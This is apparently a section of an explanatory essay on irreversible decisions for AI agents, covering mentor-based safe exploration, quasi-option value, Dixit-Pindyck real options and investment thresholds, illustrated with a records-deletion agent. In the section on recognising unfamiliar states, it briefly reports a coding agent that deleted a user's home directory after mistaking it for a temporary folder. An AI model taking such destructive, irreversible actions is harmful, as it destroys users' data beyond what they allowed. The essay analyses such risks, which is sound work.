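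A proof discards every state that the agent cannot reach from the start, but this does not remove every trap. The agent can reach Hell from the room with two doors, so Hell stays in the model even though there is no way back. A commenter under Kosoy's post, michaelcohen, had suspected that discarding unreachable states limits the result to environments without traps.

Cohen and colleagues also propose Mentee, an agent that lets a mentor explore on its behalf, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor in any computable environment and stops asking the mentor to explore. But this guarantee again measures the agent's performance from wherever it has ended up, so it gives little information about the early period.

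### Whether the mentor is good enough

All these results compare the agent with its mentor or rely on the mentor to avoid traps. Suppose the records manager makes a disastrous deletion once in 100,000 decisions. Her chance of making a million decisions without such a deletion is about 0.005%. An agent that matches her perfectly has no regret relative to her, but it will almost certainly cause a disaster over those million decisions. Plaut, Zhu and Russell say that dangerous applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications for which no such mentor exists.

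Kosoy admits that the advisor's conditions are unrealistic for humans. They also assume an advisor who already avoids every catastrophe, so they leave out a main reason for wanting capable AI, which is to prevent catastrophes that people can't prevent by themselves.

What the agent asks its mentor also matters. The theorems assume that the mentor chooses the action. Cohen and colleagues note that people may avoid a dangerous series of actions only because it is too complicated or strange to occur to them, and might not recognise the danger if an agent proposed it. A records manager who chooses what to delete may therefore be a safer guide than one who approves or rejects a list the agent proposes.

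### When nobody can answer in time

These theorems assume that the mentor answers before the agent has to act. That assumption is reasonable for deletions, which can usually wait overnight, but not for a car that meets something strange at full speed.

Liaw and Plaut replace the mentor with an option to do nothing. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either abstains, which always gives a reward of 0, or commits to a policy it learned earlier. The reward for committing is at most 1 but has no lower bound. The policy works well in a familiar situation, and its reward can change only gradually as situations become less similar to that one.

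They prove that the agent has to take this distance into account. If very unusual situations are common enough, an agent that always commits on its first step can have an infinite expected loss. But caution doesn't always help. Suppose every situation is at distance $T$ from the familiar one. In one possible world committing always yields 1, and in another it yields $1-LT$. An agent that never commits loses $T$ in the good world, and an agent that commits even once loses $LT-1$ in the bad one. Abstaining gives no information about what committing would have yielded, so the agent can't tell which world it is in, as in the example of the room with two doors.

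Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm commits only within a trusted region around the familiar situation, and stops committing wherever the evidence shows that doing so causes harm. Its regret grows more slowly than time if situations come from a fixed distribution, though again it grows quickly with the number of dimensions. The algorithm also assumes that abstaining is safe. Keeping a batch for another night is usually safe, but a surgical robot can't safely stop halfway through an operation.

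### Recognising what is unfamiliar

An agent that asks for help whenever it is in an unfamiliar state must be able to recognize unfamiliar states. The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues relies on measuring the distances between states perfectly. They describe detecting unfamiliar inputs as a major open problem and say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

Mistakes in the distance measure are dangerous because they give the agent no warning. The coding agent that deleted a user's home directory in 2026 took it for a temporary folder. It would have found many similar cases in which a mentor had approved the deletion, so it would have gone ahead without asking. Likewise, two batches of invoices may look the same to the records agent even though one is evidence in a lawsuit, unless someone has noted this in the files. The assumption of local generalisation then fails because the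 agent's description of the situation lacks the fact that distinguishes the two batches.

A person can label states as irreversible after the event, as in the robot experiments described earlier, but only where a rescue is possible. Plaut and colleagues suggest letting agents learn from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic, as people do after food poisoning, though their current model does not include such experiences.

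### Are most actions recoverable enough?

Someone who builds ordinary software agents may find this too pessimistic, because most sensible actions have no important irreversible consequences. The world never returns to exactly the same state, but it often gets close enough that the difference doesn't matter. If an agent can always recover from its mistakes in a reasonable time, the usual theorems should hold approximately, with an error that depends on how closely the recovery approximates a reset.

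Most of what agents do is recoverable, but it is risky for an agent to treat every action that way. If 1% of a million decisions are irreversible, those 10,000 decisions may include all the catastrophes. If the company can identify them in advance, for instance by classifying the agent's tools, the agent can ask about each one and learn the rest by trial and error. That takes fewer questions than the general algorithm needs even in one dimension.

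So the reply works best for an agent whose irreversible actions are rare and easy to spot, such as a coding agent that works on staged copies and publishes its changes once a week. It works much less well for the records agent, which saves the company money by taking irreversible actions 50 times a night. The manager can show the agent what she would do with each batch, but she doesn't know whether a court will ask for it next year any more than the agent does.

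## Calculating what it is worth to wait and learn

By next year the records manager may know more about a batch, but she can act on what she learns only if the agent hasn't already deleted the batch. In the 1970s, economists who studied the loss of wilderness worked out how to calculate the value of keeping such a choice open.

### Why waiting pays even for someone who doesn't mind risk

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a planner who can develop a piece of wild land now, develop it later or leave it alone. Development is irreversible, its future costs are uncertain, and the planner will learn more about them over time. Arrow and Fisher showed that the prospect of learning gives preservation extra value, which they called quasi-option value.

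Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result in the same year. His example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners often replace each uncertain quantity with its average and then choose as if the average were certain. Henry proved that this shortcut leads them to make irreversible decisions too often.

The shortcut fails because it ignores how the planner could use what they learn. Suppose a forest will turn out to be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal probability, and a road through it is worth 60. The forest is worth 50 on average, so the road looks better. But a planner who waits to learn the forest's value can keep the forest if it is worth 100 and build the road if it is worth nothing. Waiting therefore yields $\tfrac12\cdot100+\tfrac12\cdot60=80$ on average, minus any loss from the delay.

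The 80 and the 60 are plain averages, so even someone who doesn't care about risk would prefer the 80.

### An older meaning of "option value"

The economist Burton Weisbrod had introduced the term "option value" ten years earlier with a different meaning. *Quasi-Option Value* (Graham-Tomasi, 1993) explains that later research traced Weisbrod's option value to risk aversion. Suppose a customer has a 10% chance of losing $100 if the company no longer has a certain file. The expected loss is $10, but a cautious customer might pay $12 to make sure the company keeps the file. The extra $2 is option value in Weisbrod's sense. A customer indifferent to risk would pay $10, so the option value would be zero.

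Option value can be negative, because preserving something may bring its own risks. *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation* (Fisher and Krutilla, 1983) mentions floods and power failures, which a dam might have prevented. Similarly, stored records can leak. Quasi-option value, by contrast, comes from learning, so it would be zero if nobody expected to learn anything, however cautious they were.

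### The two-period model

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, reduces the problem to two periods. In the first, the decision-maker either acts ($x_1=1$) or holds off ($x_1=0$). Someone who holds off can still choose either course in the second period, but acting is irreversible, so $x_1=1$ forces $x_2=1$. The total value is

$$u_1(x_1)+u_2(x_1,x_2,\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for whatever is uncertain and $u_2$ is already discounted to today. The decision-maker finds out $\theta$ between the two periods, whether or not they have acted. (Some facts come to light only if one acts, and that changes the results.)

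Acting now leaves nothing to decide later, so it has a single value:

$$V(1)=u_1(1)+\mathbb E\big[u_2(1,1,\theta)\big].$$

The value of holding off depends on what the decision-maker will know and be able to do in the second period:

$$V^{l}(0)=u_1(0)+\mathbb E\big[\max\{u_2(0,0,\theta),\,u_2(0,1,\theta)\}\big]$$

$$V^{p}(0)=u_1(0)+\max\big\{\mathbb E[u_2(0,0,\theta)],\,\mathbb E[u_2(0,1,\theta)]\big\}$$

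$$V^{n}(0)=u_1(0)+\mathbb E\big[u_2(0,0,\theta)\big]$$

With learning ($l$), the decision-maker sees $\theta$ before choosing the better course, so the calculation takes the maximum for each $\theta$ and then averages. With postponement ($p$), they can still act later but must choose using what they know today, so the calculation averages first and then takes the maximum. With now-or-never ($n$), if they don't act now, they never can.

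Traeger builds three quantities from these values. Net present value (NPV) is the value of acting now compared with never acting. Simple option value (SOV) is what it adds to be able to act later when no news is coming. Quasi-option value (QOV) is what the news adds, given that the decision-maker has held off:

$$\text{NPV}=V(1)-V^{n}(0),\qquad \text{SOV}=V^{p}(0)-V^{n}(0),\qquad \text{QOV}=V^{l}(0)-V^{p}(0).$$

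Neither option value can be negative, because extra choices and news do no harm to someone who is free to ignore them. Fisher and Hanemann (1989) prove this for quasi-option value in *Option Value*, using Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of a maximum is at least as large as the maximum of the averages. The two are equal, and quasi-option value is zero, if the same second-period choice would be best whatever the news.

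A decision-maker who expects to learn should act now only if $V(1)$ is greater than $V^{l}(0)$. Subtracting $V^{n}(0)$ from both sides turns this into Traeger's rule:

$$\text{act now if}\quad \text{NPV}>\text{QOV}+\text{SOV}.$$

The last term is easy to forget. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and pays either 4 or nothing, with equal probability, so its NPV is 1. Suppose a delay of one period multiplies all costs and payoffs by 0.9. Without news, the delayed project is worth 0.9, which is the simple option value. With news, the decision-maker goes ahead only in the good case, so the delayed project is worth $\tfrac12\cdot0.9\cdot3=1.35$. Quasi-option value is the difference, 0.45. That is less than the NPV, but the two option values add up to 1.35, which is more than the NPV, so it is better to wait.

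Equivalently, the decision-maker should wait if quasi-option value, the value of what they would learn by waiting, exceeds the cost of delay without news, which is $\text{NPV}-\text{SOV}$, or 0.1 in this example. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives a similar rule for business investment, in which a firm should go ahead only when deferring the project would cost more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

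### One batch of records

Suppose deleting a batch of records saves the company $10 in storage fees in each of two periods. With probability $p$, the company will need the records, and it finds out whether it does at the start of the second period. If it needs them but deletes them in either period, it loses $150. There is no discounting.

Keeping the batch for good saves nothing and loses nothing, so $V^{n}(0)=0$. Deleting it now gives

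$$\text{NPV}=20-150p.$$

If the company waits and learns, it keeps the batch when it turns out to need it and otherwise deletes it and saves one period's fee. Waiting is therefore worth $V^{l}(0)=10(1-p)$. If the company waited but learned nothing, it could delete the batch in the second period for an expected $10-150p$, or keep it if that amount were negative. So

$$\text{SOV}=\max\{0,\;10-150p\},\qquad \text{QOV}=10(1-p)-\text{SOV}.$$

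| Chance that the company needs the batch | NPV | SOV | QOV | Value of waiting (SOV + QOV) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17 | 7 | 2.8 | 9.8 | Delete |
| 5% | 12.5 | 2.5 | 7 | 9.5 | Delete |
| 10% | 5 | 0 | 9 | 9 | Wait |
| 15% | −2.5 | 0 | 8.5 | 8.5 | Wait |

At 10%, deletion has a positive NPV, so a standard cost-benefit test would approve it. But waiting is worth $9 and deleting only $5. At 2%, the company should delete the batch now, even though deletion is irreversible and it would learn something by waiting. Irreversibility lowers the benefits of acting, but those benefits still have to be weighed against the costs, and Arrow and Fisher never meant their result as a ban on irreversible acts.

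The company is indifferent between deleting and waiting when

$$20-150p=10(1-p),\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\tfrac{10}{140}\approx7.1\%.$$

The NPV reaches zero only at $p=20/150$, or about 13.3%. Between 7.1% and 13.3%, a planner who looks only at NPV deletes batches that the company should have kept for another period. Below 7.1% the planner is right to delete, and above 13.3% it keeps the batch anyway.

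Quasi-option value is highest at a probability of about 6.7%, where it reaches $9.33. At that probability, a company without news would find it hardest to decide what to do in the second period, so news helps it most. The company should still delete the batch right away, because the NPV of $10 is higher than the quasi-option value.

### Why the rule does not replace a limit on lifetime risk

For a loss of $L$ instead of $150, the break-even probability is $10/(L-10)$. If the worst case is a lost lawsuit that costs $10 million, the company should wait whenever the chance of it is above about one in a million. Risks below this threshold still add up. The records agent makes 182,500 deletions in ten years, and if each carries a risk just under one in a million, the chance of at least one such loss is about 17%.

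The earlier limit, for a lifetime risk of 1%, allowed each deletion a risk of only about 0.00000005, roughly a twentieth of what the waiting rule allows. The two results differ because the waiting rule compares averages, and on average a million small savings can offset one enormous loss. That is reasonable if the company would survive the loss. If it wouldn't, the lifetime limit has to be applied first, and the waiting rule can only help to choose among the deletions that the limit allows.

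### How much the delay reveals

In the calculation so far, the company learns everything it needs to know by the second period. Suppose instead that, if a court is going to ask for the batch, the company hears about it in time with probability $r$. If it hears nothing, it deletes the batch. With $p=10\%$, waiting is then worth

$$10(1-0.1r)-150\cdot0.1(1-r)=14r-5,$$

or nothing if this is negative, since the company can always keep the batch. Deleting now is worth $5, so waiting is better only if $r$ is above 71%. If the company would hear of only half the requests in time, waiting is worth $2 and it should delete now.

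A holding period as short as Railway's 48 hours would be worth almost nothing for old records, because it would put $r$ close to zero.

### Deleting part of a collection

The result that the prospect of new information favours waiting is clearest for all-or-nothing choices. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of the conclusions must change when a planner can develop any fraction of the land. Graham-Tomasi writes that without further assumptions, the prospect of better information need not make a planner more cautious. Staying flexible makes later information more useful, but it also has drawbacks, which sometimes outweigh the gain.

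*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the effect holds more widely than economists generally recognise. One exception is when a decision-maker is very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

Fisher and Krutilla suggest dividing the land into separate areas and making an all-or-nothing decision about each. This restores the original result if the benefits of developing one area don't depend on what happens to the others. Records already come in batches, so for ordinary invoices the company can make the calculation one batch at a time. But if a single lawsuit would require every batch from the same project, the batches aren't independent, and the company has to consider them together.

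### How large the value can be

The economists Fisher and Hanemann worked through a partly hypothetical case about a wild relative of corn that grows in a remote part of Mexico. The plant is a perennial, so a successful hybrid might spare farmers from replanting every year. They assumed a 25% chance that preserving its habitat would bring any such benefit. Expected future benefits were $0.763 billion from preservation and $3.111 billion from development.

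Even with such lopsided figures, quasi-option value came to $0.328 billion. Developing the land now would make sense only if the immediate benefits of development exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount. A planner who ignored the chance of learning would develop the land even if the immediate benefits of doing so were only a dollar higher than those of preservation.

Estimates from real decisions are rare. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues. Quasi-option value justified keeping more forest, but it mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the compensation people implicitly wanted for deciding now instead of after another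 year of learning was over 75% of what they would pay on average for the cleanup.

The result in the records example also depends on the dollar value assigned to the loss. If the loss is $300 instead of $150, the break-even point falls from 7.1% to 3.4%. A company that has only guessed at the loss should probably improve that estimate before refining anything else.

### Quasi-option value and the value of information

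Since quasi-option value comes from learning, it would be natural to equate it with what decision theorists call the value of information. This is how much better off a decision-maker expects to be because news is coming, if they make the best first move in either case:

$$\text{value of information}=\max\{V^{l}(0),V(1)\}-\max\{V^{p}(0),V(1)\}.$$

Quasi-option value compares the same two situations but assumes that the decision-maker holds off in both. Hanemann showed, in an argument that Fisher and Krutilla also set out, that quasi-option value is a different quantity from the value of information and is never smaller.

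The records example shows all the possible cases. At $p=15\%$, the company would keep the batch for now whether or not news was coming, so quasi-option value and the value of the news are both $8.50. At 10%, quasi-option value is $9, but if no news were coming, the company would delete the batch immediately and expect $5, so the news is worth only $4. At 2%, the company deletes the batch now in any case, so the news is worth nothing, although quasi-option value is still $2.80.

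This matters if the company has to pay to find out whether it needs the batch. At 10%, it should pay up to $4 for a service that will reliably provide the answer by the second period. If it relied on quasi-option value, it might pay $9.

Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004) explain in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?* that new information has no economic value if it arrives after an irreversible act, while someone who has waited can still use it to change course.

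### The dispute over the Dixit-Pindyck value

Finance has its own version of the idea. In a 1994 book, the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck compared an opportunity to invest with a call option, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a set price. Such an opportunity is called a real option when it concerns a factory or a mine instead of a share. Its value, in Traeger's notation, is

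$$\text{DP}=\max\{V(1),V^{l}(0)\}-\max\{V(1),V^{n}(0)\}.$$

The calculation compares the best a decision-maker can do when free to wait and learn with the best they can do when they must act now or never.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, claimed that the Dixit-Pindyck value and quasi-option value are formally equivalent. If so, environmental economists could use the much larger literature on investment and financial options. Fisher wrote each value as a difference between two maxima and cancelled the terms that appeared on both sides. But the terms cancel only if the decision-maker would hold off both when it must decide now or never and when it can wait and learn. In the records example at 10%, the company deletes the batch in the first case and keeps it in the second, so the terms don't cancel, and quasi-option value is $9 while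 the Dixit-Pindyck value is $4.

Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, pointed out the flaw and split the Dixit-Pindyck value into quasi-option value and the value of pure postponement. The value of pure postponement, $V^{p}(0)-V(1)$, is what the decision-maker gains or loses by delaying when there is nothing to learn. At 10%, quasi-option value is \$9 and pure postponement is worth −\$5, so the Dixit-Pindyck value is \$4.

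Aslaksen and Synnestvedt think both sides missed something. Fisher overlooked the case in which an uninformed decision-maker would act now, and Mensink and Requate overlooked the case in which that decision-maker would hold off. In the second case the two values can coincide, as they do for the records at 15%, where both are $8.50. Traeger gives a formula that covers every case:

$$\text{DP}=\text{QOV}+\text{SOV}-\max\{\text{NPV},0\}-\min\{V^{l}(0)-V(1),\,0\}.$$

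The last term keeps the Dixit-Pindyck value from going below zero when acting now is best. At 2%, for example, the formula gives $2.8+7-17+7.2=0$.

Either value leads to the right decision if the decision-maker uses it with its own rule. With the quasi-option value, the decision-maker compares the project's net present value with the sum of the quasi-option value and the simple option value. With the Dixit-Pindyck value, the decision-maker waits if that value is positive. If it is zero, they act if the net present value is positive and otherwise drop the project.

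Mixing the two rules causes mistakes because the Dixit-Pindyck value already takes the NPV into account. At 10%, someone who checks whether the NPV exceeds the Dixit-Pindyck value finds that 5 is greater than 4 and deletes a batch the company should keep. The same mistake happens at every probability between 7.1% and about 10.3%. It is easy to make, since even the OECD's chapter distinguishes the two values at the beginning but treats them as the same in its conclusion.

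### Why a good planner needs no bonus for waiting

A planner who maximises expected utility correctly doesn't need quasi-option value. For the batch at 10%, such a planner calculates that waiting is worth $9 and deleting is worth $5, and so waits. The $9 already includes the value of anything the company could do with the news.

The value of waiting already includes quasi-option value, so adding it again would count it twice. At $p=5\%$, waiting is worth $9.50 and deleting $12.50, so the company should delete the batch. If the planner adds $7 of quasi-option value, waiting appears to be worth $16.50, and the company pays to store a batch it should have deleted. This mistake lowers the probability above which the planner waits from 7.1% to about 3.6%.

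Fisher and Hanemann (1985) accept the objection in *Quasi-Option Value*, a reply to the economist A. Myrick Freeman, who had questioned whether quasi-option value must be positive. They thought he had confused it with the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative. For the batch at 5%, quasi-option value is $7, while the net benefit of waiting rather than deleting is −$3.

They agreed with Freeman, however, that nobody can estimate quasi-option value separately and then add it to a correct analysis as one more benefit, because it is a result of that analysis. In a later book that the OECD's chapter quotes, Freeman and colleagues call quasi-option value "a benefit of adopting better decision-making procedures".

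Fisher and Hanemann describe quasi-option value as a shadow tax on development, a charge that exists only in the planner's calculation. It corrects a planner who ignores later learning. At 10%, this planner thinks waiting is worth nothing, because deleting the batch in the second period without news would lose $5 on average, so the company would keep it. Deleting now seems to be worth $5, so the planner deletes. A $9 charge on deletion lowers its apparent value to −$4, and the planner waits, as a planner who accounted for later learning would have done without the charge.

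The charge measures how much the planner undervalues waiting, which can be more than the company loses by the mistake. At 10%, the planner undervalues waiting by $9, but the company loses only $4 because deleting the batch still brings in $5 on average. At 2%, the planner undervalues waiting by $2.80, but the company loses nothing because deleting is the right choice anyway.

Many planners replace uncertain benefits with their averages. Fisher admits that this may seem irrational, but says that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have done it. An agent trained on separate episodes may make the same error for a different reason. Even if the records agent's designers penalize each deletion by the full expected loss, the agent assigns no value to keeping a batch until an audit closes, because the decision that would use the audit's result belongs to another episode.

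The designers could extend the objective over many nights and let the agent carry forward what it learns. The agent would then account for the value of waiting on its own, provided that it planned well and had a good model of what information to expect. If they can't do that, they could leave the agent as it is and add a penalty for each deletion. To set the penalty correctly, they would first have to work out what waiting is worth for each kind of record, and they could already use that calculation to decide which batches to keep.

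## Setting the threshold for acting, and knowing when delay is worse

In the two-period example, the company had only two chances to decide about a batch of records. Most real choices stay open for longer, and information arrives a little each month instead of all at once. In the 1980s, financial economists worked out when to stop waiting in such cases. Their rule is to commit once the benefit exceeds the cost by a certain factor.

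### A choice that stays open

*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) begins with a government that plans to build a canal through Everglades National Park. The canal would bring benefits with a present value of $V$ and cost $I$, which covers both construction and the lost value of the park to visitors. The government can delay the canal indefinitely, but it can't undo the damage after building it.

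The government knows what $V$ is today but not what it will be next year. McDonald and Siegel assume that it changes according to

$$dV=\alpha V\,dt+\sigma V\,dz .$$

In words, $V$ grows at an average rate $\alpha$, and random percentage changes push it above or below that path. The volatility $\sigma$ is the typical size of these changes over a year. Under this assumption, the best policy is to commit as soon as $V$ reaches

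$$V^*=\frac{b}{b-1}\,I .$$

The number $b$ is always greater than 1, so $V^*$ is always greater than $I$. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, calculates it from three inputs:

$$b=\frac12-\frac{r-y}{\sigma^2}+\sqrt{\Big(\frac{r-y}{\sigma^2}-\frac12\Big)^2+\frac{2r}{\sigma^2}} .$$

Here $r$ is the interest rate on a riskless investment and $\sigma$ is the volatility. The payout rate $y$ is the finished project's annual income as a share of its value. Anyone who waits goes without this income, so $y$ measures the cost of waiting.

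### Why the threshold is higher than the cost

*A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment* (Dixit, Pindyck and Sodal, 1997) explains the rule as a choice between a larger gain and an earlier one. Suppose a planner plans to commit when $V$ first reaches some level $X$. A higher $X$ means a larger gain, $X-I$, but probably a longer wait. If $V$ is $V_0$ today, a dollar received when $V$ reaches $X$ is worth $(V_0/X)^b$ dollars now, on average. So $b$ is about the percentage by which the present value of that dollar falls when $X$ rises by 1%.

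The planner picks the $X$ that maximises

$$(X-I)\Big(\frac{V_0}{X}\Big)^{b}.$$

At the maximum, $X=b(X-I)$, and solving for $X$ gives the threshold. For a project that costs 100 and is worth 100 today, with $b=2$:

| Commit when $V$ reaches | Gain at that point | Present value of a dollar received then | Value of the plan today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 150 | 50 | 0.44 | 22 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.25 | 25 |
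| 300 | 200 | 0.11 | 22 |

The project's net present value is zero, but the right to start it later is worth 25. The threshold doesn't have to be exact, since a planner who commits at 150 or waits for 300 still gets 89% of the maximum.

Suppose $V$ has risen to 150. Committing now gains 50, while the option to commit now or later is worth about 56. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) identifies the difference, about 6, as what traders call the time value of an option. This difference shrinks to zero when $V$ reaches 200, at which point there is no reason to wait.

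### Putting numbers on the threshold

With interest and payout rates of 4%, the formula gives:

| Volatility per year | $b$ | Commit when $V$ reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.37 | $1.4\,I$ |
| 20% | 2.00 | $2.0\,I$ |
| 30% | 1.57 | $2.8\,I$ |
| 40% | 1.37 | $3.7\,I$ |

Pindyck considers volatility of 20% or 30% conservative for many projects. More volatility makes the opportunity more valuable, because the planner can take advantage of a rise and ignore a fall, but it also makes the planner more reluctant to commit. Pindyck thinks this may help explain what oil companies did in the mid-1980s. Oil prices had fallen and become harder to predict, and the companies paid more than ever for land with oil under it while spending less on developing it.

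A higher payout rate means the planner gives up more by waiting. At 20% volatility, doubling the payout rate to 8% lowers the threshold from $2I$ to about $1.4I$. If the payout rate were zero, the planner would lose nothing by waiting and should never commit.

McDonald and Siegel show that only the ratio of benefit to cost matters, so the rule also works when the cost fluctuates instead of the benefit. Suppose a company pays $40,000 a year to store an archive. At 4% interest, deleting the archive saves fees with a present value of $1 million. Under a simple cost-benefit test, the company would delete the archive once the expected loss from not having it fell below $1 million. If the estimate of that loss moves up or down by about 20% a year, with no trend, the company should wait until it falls below $500,000. If the estimate moves by about 40% a year, the company should wait until it falls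 below about $268,000.

If $V$ tends to return to a normal level, a planner should accept a smaller margin over the project's cost when $V$ is temporarily high, because the peak probably won't last. In an example from Dixit and colleagues, the normal level is 1. Their figures imply that the planner should start a project costing about 1.77 when $V$ reaches 2, which is only 13% above the cost. If $V$ had no normal level, the planner would wait until it was 86% above the cost.

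### Why the formula suits catastrophes poorly

The formula assumes that the opportunity never expires, that nobody else can take it, and that news arrives whether or not the planner acts. It also assumes that the planner knows the volatility and that $V$ changes smoothly. Pindyck's version requires traded assets whose prices move in step with $V$, as oil futures do for an oil field. Without such assets, a planner can still use the formula but has to choose a discount rate, and Pindyck says there is no theory for choosing the right one.

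The assumptions of known volatility and smooth change cause the most trouble when the worry is a disaster that has never happened. Analysts estimate volatility from past changes, and such a disaster has caused none. Suppose the estimated value of a new system has moved by 10% a year, which gives a threshold of $1.42I$, and the system might cause a loss of $100I$. McDonald and Siegel intend $V$ to be a best guess that includes all such risks, so analysts should subtract the expected loss. If the chance of disaster is one in 10,000, they subtract $0.01I$, which hardly matters. If it is one in 240, the expected loss is as large as the threshold's margin of $0.42I$ above $I$. The decision then depends on a probability that the analysts may not know to within a factor of ten.

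When $V$ changes smoothly, bad news arrives gradually, so a patient planner can see it coming. A court order for deleted files arrives all at once, and a quiet period beforehand is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if the chance of a disaster is 1% a year, there is about a 90% chance of ten years without one.

The formula is therefore most useful for losses that are permanent but bearable, and that can be estimated partly from past experience. Even for these losses, waiting is not always better than acting.

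### When only acting brings the information

Freeman objected to Arrow and Fisher's argument, arguing that a planner may have to develop some of the land to find out what development would do. In their reply, Fisher and Hanemann called this dependent learning, as distinct from independent learning, in which information comes with time or from separate research. They agreed with Freeman that dependent learning strengthens the case for some development.

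Suppose a company has 100 similar batches of records. As before, storing a batch costs $10 in each of two periods, and deleting one that the company turns out to need costs $150. There is a 10% chance that the company will need all of the batches and a 90% chance that it will need none. It can find out only by deleting some and seeing what happens.

- Deleting all 100 now is worth $500 on average, or $5 each.
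- Keeping them all is worth nothing, because the company never learns anything.
- Deleting one now and deciding about the rest in the second period is worth $5 + 99 × $9, or $896.

If the chance of needing the records were 15%, the first deletion would lose $2.50 on average but would still be worthwhile for what it revealed about the other 99.

The result depends on how much the company must delete to get the answer. If it had to delete 50 batches, the plan would be worth $700. Freeman assumed that any amount of development reveals everything, which is the most favorable case for a small test. Fisher and Hanemann thought the right amount of development depends on how quickly further development stops adding information.

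They also doubted that dependent learning is common in environmental decisions. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the coast of California, but biologists can study a forest for medicinal plants without anyone cutting it down. A planner should therefore check whether research, or someone who already knows, could supply the answer before treating a trial as necessary.

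*An Irreversible Investment Problem with a Learning-by-Doing Feature* (Ekström, Kitapbayev and colleagues, 2026) studies a case between the two. An investor receives noisy evidence about whether a project is good or bad. The evidence becomes clearer as the investor puts in more money, which cannot be withdrawn. Under certain conditions on how fast the evidence improves, the best policy is to invest gradually, adding a little whenever the probability that the project is good reaches a new high and pausing when it falls. A firm might expand a wind farm this way as it learns about the weather and the maintenance costs.

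An agent can commit gradually only if the act can be divided. The agent in the room with two one-way doors can't go partway into Hell to see what it is like.

### When doing nothing is irreversible

In the examples so far, waiting has kept the choice open, but *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) describes a polluted lake where waiting can remove it. If nutrients from sewage keep flowing in, algae take over and trout die out. Another species may then take the trout's place and keep them from returning even after the water is clean. An authority that waits for better evidence before acting may therefore get it too late to save the trout.

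Suppose treating the sewage costs $10 million in each of two periods. There is a 10% chance that the lake is fragile, in which case leaving the sewage untreated in either period does $150 million of permanent damage. At the start of the second period, the authority will learn whether the lake is fragile. If it treats the sewage now, it pays $10 million and has a 10% chance of having to pay another $10 million, so the expected cost is $11 million. Doing nothing has an expected cost of $15 million. An authority that ignored what it will learn would compare $15 million with $20 million for treatment in both periods, and would do nothing.

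The calculation is the same as for the batch of records, with treatment in place of storage. In both cases, the chance of learning more favours the option that keeps the choice open, which for the lake means acting at once. Similarly, if a storage provider is about to shut down, a company that does nothing will lose its files. It should copy them now and decide later which ones it needs.

Fisher and Hanemann call a period critical if an authority that doesn't act during it expects that acting later will never be worthwhile, whatever it learns. The extinction of the trout makes a period critical only if people value the trout enough to change what the authority would do. If the damage becomes permanent only after a delay, the authority can still use what it learns in the meantime. The prospect of learning may then strengthen or weaken the case for acting immediately.

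Precaution can be irreversible too. De Lara (2018), in *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"*, mentions later work by Kolstad, Pindyck, and Fisher and Narain on the sunk costs of protecting the environment. Suppose the authority has to build a treatment plant for $10 million, and nobody will buy the plant if it turns out to be unnecessary. If the authority waits one period, it can build only if the lake proves fragile, but a fragile lake may be past saving by then, with probability $q$. In millions of dollars, the expected cost of waiting is

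$$0.1\,\big[150q+10(1-q)\big]=1+14q .$$

Building now is better if $q$ is above 64%. The planner therefore has to estimate how likely each option is to cause a permanent loss and how large that loss would be, not just note that one option is irreversible.

### When others can move first

Another company may take the opportunity while the planner waits. Pindyck's example is a market with room for only one firm, where a competitor is about to enter. The firm must then invest now or never, so the ordinary NPV test applies.

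If nobody knows when a rival will appear, McDonald and Siegel add the yearly chance of losing the opportunity to the discount rate. With 4% interest, 20% volatility and no expected growth in $V$, the threshold is $2I$. A 10% yearly chance that the opportunity disappears lowers it to about $1.46I$. They had in mind high-technology firms, whose new products may become worthless when someone else introduces a better version. The adjustment accounts for losing an opportunity before the planner takes it, but not for a disaster caused by taking it.

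The rival is not just a piece of bad luck, however, since it is also deciding whether to wait. Fujii and Ishikawa (2011), in *Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry and Dixit-Pindyck option values under strategic interactions*, study two players who can each develop a resource now or wait to learn whether development is harmful. How the later profits are divided depends on who moves first. These two examples follow from their model:

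| Who gets the larger share later | Both wait | One acts, the other waits | Both act now |
|---|---|---|---|
| The follower | 10 each | 8 for the leader, 14 for the follower | 11 each |
| The leader | 10 each | 12 for the leader, 4 for the follower | 8 each |

In the first game, each player does better by waiting, whatever the other does, so both wait and get 10. They would have got 11 if neither had been able to wait. In the second game, each player does better by acting, whatever the other does, so both act and get 8, although they would have got 10 by waiting. The freedom to wait can never harm a single decision-maker, but Fujii and Ishikawa show that with two it can lower the total. The same is true of better information.

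A company in the second game may be right that its rival will act anyway, and right to act itself if only its own profit counts. It would still gain from an agreement to wait that both sides could enforce. The table also leaves out losses to everyone else, which belong in the calculation if the rush puts other people's files at risk.

### When delay costs more than it teaches

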